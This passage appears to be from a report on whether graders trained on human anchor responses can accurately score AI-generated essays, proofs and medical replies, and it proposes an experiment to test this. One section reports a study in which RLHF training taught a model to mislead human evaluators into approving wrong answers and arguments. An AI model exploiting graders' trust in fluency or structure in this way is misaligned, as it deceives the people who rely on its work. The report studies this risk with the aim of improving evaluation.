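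OpenAI also asked other experts to review GPT-5's work in cases where an earlier grader had preferred a person's. The new experts preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. The true rate of reversal could be higher, because the rating options revealed the earlier grader's preference, just as the A-level supervisors could see the examiner's marks.

The same figures provide a check on OpenAI's automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less often than another expert did. If experts are right 82% of the time and errors are independent, the software would be right only about 74% of the time, a gap of eight points. The gap in agreement is smaller because the experts make errors too. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses GDPval's comparisons with an AI judge and reports agreement of 72.3% to 77.2% among three AI models, which does not show whether experts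 would agree with them.

### Physicians as rubric writers

The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped to develop HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, and that physicians wrote its rubrics. Their judgement therefore affects the scores before anyone grades an answer, much as a range-finding panel's does.

If a physician writing a rubric forgets to require a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, two graders who follow the rubric perfectly will both give full marks to an answer without the warning. A second physician could catch the omission by writing criteria for the same conversation without seeing the first set. Some differences between the two sets would reflect variation in medical practice between countries, and the rest would show how much a model's score depends on which physician wrote the rubric.

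## Do anchors drawn from human work prepare graders for AI-generated work?

Designers of an AI evaluation could borrow anchors from school testing, where panels have already scored and annotated many human responses. This would save most of the effort of range-finding. But graders trained on human anchors may learn to trust signs of quality that AI models can produce even in poor responses.

### How a learned cue can mislead

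In human work, many visible features correlate with sound reasoning. A student who writes clear, well-organised paragraphs has usually thought the argument through, and a student who works out every line of algebra usually understands the proof. Graders who read enough anchors learn these associations even if no annotation mentions them. The associations are useful because a grader can notice fluent prose in seconds but may need minutes to check an argument.

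In an invented example, half of a set of human essays have sound arguments. The prose is fluent in 80% of the sound essays and 20% of the unsound ones. A grader who concentrates on the argument judges it correctly 75% of the time, whether or not the prose is fluent.

Suppose the grader reads a fluent essay whose argument seems unsound. Based on fluency alone, the odds are 4 to 1 that the essay is sound. Based on the grader's reading of the argument alone, they are 3 to 1 that it is unsound. Together, the odds are 4 to 3 that the essay is sound, so on human work the grader does best by trusting fluency whenever the two conflict. Now suppose that an AI model's essays are also half sound, but all of them are fluent.

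| Grader goes by | Correct on human essays | Correct on AI essays | Unsound AI essays accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Their own reading of the argument | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Anchors, qualifying sets and validity responses drawn from human work would all favour a grader who scores by fluency. Two such graders would also agree on AI essays, so double scoring wouldn't reveal that they were relying on fluency.

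The argument needs graders to rely on cues like this in practice, and it needs the cues to be less informative in AI work.

### Where AI work breaks the usual pattern

There is decent evidence that some familiar cues are unreliable in AI work. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems. The solutions came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams had built on publicly available models. The referees repeatedly found that the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest ones. Some solutions claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments," or cited papers that didn't contain the result. In a student's proof, careful work on the easy parts would be a fair sign that the student could manage the rest.

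Incorrect solutions from models also rarely include a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. Of more than 1,700 that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 did, and OpenAI's o3 wrote all but five of those. A correct final answer can also mislead graders. On contest problems with a final answer, requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had found the right answer about equally often.

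Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the same gap in medicine. Researchers analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors and compared AI-drafted replies with real ones. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one."

Students also skip hard steps and hide gaps. None of these studies measured the same cues in human work, so they don't show how much less informative the cues are in AI work.

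### Why training might transfer anyway

Graders learn the scoring criteria from anchors as well as how responses at each score tend to sound. Annotations link each score to elements of the rubric, and a grader who has learned to look for two relevant pieces of evidence can look for them in any essay. ETS also advises varying the style of the anchors at each score point, which should make graders less likely to associate a score with a particular style.

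The argument is stronger for proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In 2025, OpenAI and Google produced IMO solutions in very different styles. Commenters in the forum thread *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* described OpenAI's as oddly worded and Google's as written in polished English. One commenter read both companies' answers to three of the problems and thought they would all most likely get a 7. This was only one reader, who knew whose work it was, but it suggests that someone who follows the mathematics can ignore a strange style.

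A grader's verdict also depends on what the grader assumes. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared experts with seven AI judges on university-level proofs. The experts were more lenient than the AI judges on standard contour integrations, a technique from calculus with complex numbers. The researchers attribute this to the experts accepting unstated steps that any specialist would know. Accepting such steps is sensible between colleagues, but, as the IMO coordinators objected, a marker can't assume that an AI model has the same understanding.

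Under INSAIT's guide for judges of AI proofs, a proof fails if it omits a long algebraic calculation, even if it outlines the method. It also fails if it generalises from a pattern without proving it, or cites a theorem that the judge can't quickly find online. A judge who trained only on student scripts might not apply criteria this strictly. So grading criteria can carry over to AI work, but only if someone first revises them to cover the ways AI work goes wrong.

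### Trained graders and AI essays

The most direct evidence on trained graders comes from the GRE. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 200 essays each. Professional GRE graders, who didn't know that AI had written any of the essays, scored them on the usual 0 to 6 scale. The researchers also scored the essays with e-rater, software that ETS had developed and calibrated on human essays. These are the results for five of the models.

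| Model | Graders' average | e-rater's average | Difference | Essays to which graders gave a 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 | 99% |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 | 1.5% |

The software gave all ten models higher average scores than the graders did. Its features include counts of language errors, word length, and the number and length of an essay's parts, such as the introduction and main points, so it is similar to the invented grader who goes by fluency. The AI essays had fewer errors of usage and mechanics than a sample of human essays from 2021. A typical GPT-4o essay also had about 12 parts of roughly 44 words, while a typical human essay had about eight of 73 words. Such features can fail badly, as they did with the old Llama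 model, since the graders gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower.

GRE graders normally score human essays, yet they didn't make the software's mistake, which is evidence that criteria transfer. Zhong and colleagues also call the graders' scores more accurate than the software's, but they had no consensus scores to compare them with. They also don't report how the same graders scored human essays. The graders could have overrated GPT-4o's essays by half a point and still scored them lower than the software did.

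The essays were also fairly easy to judge. The researchers describe them as almost flawless in language but shallow, and a reader can notice shallowness without specialist knowledge. A false lemma or a wrong drug dose is harder to spot, and newer models may write less shallow essays.

### Errors that experts miss

Doctors often overlook errors in AI-written messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit any draft before "sending" it. According to Epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. Yet 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

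The experiment had no comparison group that read human-written drafts with the same errors. The physicians might have trusted a colleague's draft just as much, so the result doesn't show that AI fluency caused the misses. They were also editing messages, which probably makes people less suspicious than grading does.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) has a better comparison, though it is older and its evaluators weren't necessarily experts. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. In the study, people judged whether the answers a model gave before and after this training were correct. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on one question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. They approved of more answers after the training, though the answers weren't necessarily better, and they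 accepted more wrong arguments with complete confidence.

AI wrote the answers in both conditions, so the change came from the training, not from AI authorship. When a model was trained on a better measure of quality, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The effect of training makes the problem of learned cues more serious. If a company trains a model on scores from graders who share a habit of rewarding tidy structure, the model can learn to produce tidy structure instead of better work. Anchors that make graders score more alike could then also make them easier to mislead.

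Human review can work well when the reviewer has something to check against. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer may be able to compare such a note with a recording or a memory of the consultation, whereas the physicians in Biro's experiment had to rely on their own knowledge and the information in front of them.

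### Length, style and guesses about authorship

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-written replies to patients and reports that these replies tend to be longer than doctors' replies and often get equal or better ratings. The longer replies may have contained more useful information. Isolating the effect of length or confidence would require varying it while keeping the content the same. A limited search found no experiment that did this with expert graders.

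*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small study by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. GPT-3.5's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but the difference in accuracy wasn't significant. Using separate criteria may have helped the raters keep style out of their accuracy scores, whereas a single overall score would have favoured GPT-3.5.

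Software that grades proofs can also mistake a well-structured solution for a correct one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 solutions on which an automatic grader based on o3 had missed the experts' scores by at least two points in two or more runs. The grader sometimes gave high marks to solutions that had all the sections and lemmas the rubric mentioned, even when the central claim was false. Overall, though, it was not much more likely to give too many points than too few. It scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. These errors show that reading a rubric too literally can lead to wrong marks, but human graders may not make the same mistake.

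Graders may also react to the belief that AI wrote something. Kaur's raters recognised 73% of GPT-3.5's replies but only 50% of the doctors', so if they had to choose between the two labels, they mistook half of the doctors' replies for AI. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found much better detection among people who often use AI to write. In one test, the majority vote of five such people was right on all 60 articles, even though the AI articles, written by GPT-4o, had been paraphrased.

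Hiding the author's name probably won't hide AI authorship from graders who use these models a lot, and paraphrasing may not help. None of these studies measured how a grader's guess about authorship changes the score. Suspecting AI authorship could lower scores if graders dislike AI writing, or improve accuracy if it makes them check more carefully. Researchers could test this by giving the same response to two random groups of graders, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that AI did, or by asking graders to guess after they have entered a score.

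Abouzaid and colleagues gave the solutions random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. This hid which system had written each one, but the referees were there to assess AI work and would have known that all the solutions were AI-written, so their scores can't show whether they would have graded a person's work more leniently.

### When a new model arrives

Testing programmes can reuse anchors for years because students change slowly, but AI models can change during a single grading run. Dekoninck and colleagues collected their proofs over four weeks and, when DeepSeek released a new version of R1 partway through, replaced Grok-3-mini with it. Because the interface hid which model had written a proof, the judges may not have noticed the change.

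A new model can make anchors useless if its work never earns the scores they illustrate. If a panel in 2023 had chosen its anchors for a score of 2 from the old Llama model's essays, those anchors would not have helped graders with GPT-4o, whose essays all scored 3 or higher. Graders would have needed more examples of the difference between a 4 and a 5. A cue's value to graders can also change between models, as the value of a correct final answer did between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

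The style of AI-generated work can change too. Commenters in *openai claims imo gold medal* noticed that OpenAI's 2025 proofs were far more concise than language models' usual writing, and that most sentences weren't grammatically complete. Graders might trust a terse proof too much if their low-scoring anchors were all long and padded, or too little if their top anchors were all polished.

The usual check on drift is to have graders re-score last year's responses. If the scores match, the graders' standard hasn't moved, but they may still misjudge a new model whose errors are in places they don't look. A programme therefore needs fresh validity responses from each new model.

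As a low-effort precaution, a panel can read 20 responses from the new model before each run. If a type of error appears in 10% of the model's responses, the sample has an 88% chance of including it. The panel can then keep the old anchors that still resemble the work being graded and replace the others.

Anchors taken from AI work also have drawbacks. If every 5 comes from one model, graders may mistake that model's habits for signs of a 5, so the panel should use several models. A single model's responses also tend to get similar scores. The GRE graders gave 82.5% of Llama 3 8B's essays a 4, so a trainee who gave every essay a 4 would have a 92% chance of passing a test that drew ten of those essays and required seven correct scores.

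### A direct test

A direct test would randomly assign graders to human-only or mixed anchors and have both groups score human and AI work. A limited search of preprints found no study that did this. The closest studies each include only part of this design. The GRE study used trained graders who didn't know they were reading AI essays. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders with a master's degree or PhD studied two scored essays with detailed explanations before grading, but all of them followed the same procedure.

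In the proposed experiment, both groups would use the same rubric, number of anchors and training time. The mixed set would replace half of the human anchors with AI responses that have the same scores. Myers (2025), in a forum post for users of the Lean proof-checking software, argues that AI and human scores are properly comparable only if both come from the same rubric. The rubric would therefore need to cover AI errors from the start, so that only the anchors differ between the groups.

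The responses would need reference scores that don't depend on the cues under test. Panel members shouldn't train on either anchor set, and they should have days to judge rather than the minutes graders get. They could follow the strict rule in *RMA* (2026), a study of AI research agents, where at least three experts judge each anonymised solution independently and the verdict is "inconclusive" unless they unanimously find it "correct" or "incorrect." Removing the inconclusive responses would make the set too easy, so the experiment should keep them and report them separately.

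Abouzaid and colleagues count an error as minor if the reviewer is confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. They also told referees never to rate an understandable, correct solution below "minor revisions," however badly written, which keeps a proof from failing on style alone.

Verification can take a long time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed the evidence for ten results that OpenAI announced in August. For one chapter, they found independent confirmation that a famous conjecture is false but no independent reproduction of OpenAI's stronger result. They argue for building confidence through formal checking, human reconstruction and independent use of the results, with a public record where people can correct both the reviews and the proofs. Formal checking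 alone isn't enough, because the formal statement may not match the intended one.

An AI judge shouldn't set the reference scores. *QEDBENCH* cites a 2025 study in which AI judges recognised more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. An AI judge can also be too strict when it compares a proof with a human one. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a Claude Opus model flagged 29 errors, and two experts found that three were false alarms. In those cases, the judge had rejected correct proofs because they left out a case that a longer human proof had included.

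Software can still point the panel to possible errors. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OSVerify, a checking program running on GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu works with the program's makers, so an independent test would be reassuring. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified, and within days it withdrew three and revised 14.

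The experiment would also use planted errors. The researchers would take sound responses by people and by AI, make a second version of each with one serious error, and randomly give each grader one version. They should use the same kinds of error in both sets, including:

- a false statement in the middle of a correct argument
- a missing condition or warning
- an unsupported claim at the hardest step.

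Omissions matter because, as *For the record* points out, a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Experts should check every planted error, since many scores in Ospanov and colleagues' work were two or more points from the intended score. Some responses with natural errors should stay in the set in case planted errors are easier or harder to find.

A third version of the human responses would help to separate the effect of fluency from that of authorship. An editor could rewrite each response in polished prose without changing the content, and the panel could confirm this. If graders miss more errors in the polished versions than in the originals, fluency is misleading them.

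Suppose each grader scores 20 AI responses with planted errors, graders with human-only anchors find half of the errors on average, and graders' true detection rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The experiment would need about 16 graders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 15 percentage points, about 35 for ten points, and about 140 for five. If each grader also scored 20 error-free AI responses and 40 human ones, the 80 responses would take about three hours at the speed of Wolfe's essay graders. Proofs would take much longer.

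The researchers should count the sound responses that graders reject as well as the errors they miss. Mixed anchors might teach graders to distrust anything fluent, and graders would then catch more errors without becoming more accurate. The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| Effect of mixed anchors | What a programme could do |
|---|---|
| No clear difference on AI or human work | Keep the human anchors and spend the money on better rubrics |
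| More accurate on AI work, no worse on human work | Use mixed anchors for everyone |
| More accurate on AI work, worse on human work | Train separate groups of graders |
| More errors found, but more sound responses rejected | Add AI anchors that are fluent and correct |

In the invented example, a grader who stopped trusting fluency gained 25 points on AI essays and lost five on human ones. If real graders behave like that, a programme that grades only AI work would do better with different anchors from those used by a programme that grades both.

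A useful addition would be a group that gets human anchors and a one-page list of common AI errors. If these graders do as well as those with mixed anchors, programmes could update the list for each new model instead of holding another range-finding meeting.

The experiment should pay graders for matching the reference scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* told graders that they were more likely to win a bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders on the same essays. Using that incentive here would reward graders for making the same mistake.

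Finally, some of the test responses should come from a model that the anchors don't include. If mixed anchors help graders with the models they include but not with the new one, programmes will have to replace the anchors after every major model release.
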